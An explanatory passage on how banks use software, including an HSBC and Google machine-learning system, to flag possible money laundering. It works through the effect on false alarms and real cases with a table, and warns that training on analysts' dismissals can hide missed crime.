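Banks have to look for signs that customers are laundering money. Their software flags unusual activity, such as a series of cash deposits just below a reporting threshold, and an analyst decides whether to investigate further or report it to the authorities. Most flags are false alarms. An often-quoted estimate for traditional rule-based systems is about 95%.

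HSBC developed a machine-learning system with Google to detect suspicious activity. The bank says the system finds two to four times as much of it as earlier methods did, with 60% fewer false alarms. HSBC hasn't published the full data behind these figures, and both companies have an interest in presenting the system as a success.

Suppose reviewers received 1,000 alerts from the old system, of which 950 were false alarms and 50 were real. With 60% fewer false alarms and two to four times as many real cases, they would receive 380 false alarms and 100 to 200 real cases from the new system.

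| | Old system | New system, twice the real cases | New system, four times the real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 950 | 380 | 380 |
| Real cases | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Alerts to review | 1,000 | 480 | 580 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 5% | 21% | 34% |

Analysts would have about half as many alerts to read, and each would be at least four times as likely to matter. Most would still be false alarms, so the bank would need people to check them before it reported a customer or closed an account.

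The results are also harder to verify than those of an invoice check. An accountant can compare a posting with the invoice, but a bank often never learns whether a customer it reported was guilty. Instead, an alert usually counts as real if an analyst found the activity suspicious. If analysts dismiss a kind of alert too readily and the bank trains its next model on their decisions, the model will learn to stop raising it. The false-alarm rate will then fall even though the bank is missing more crime. To detect this, experienced investigators can examine a random sample of the activity that the system didn't flag, without seeing the system's result.
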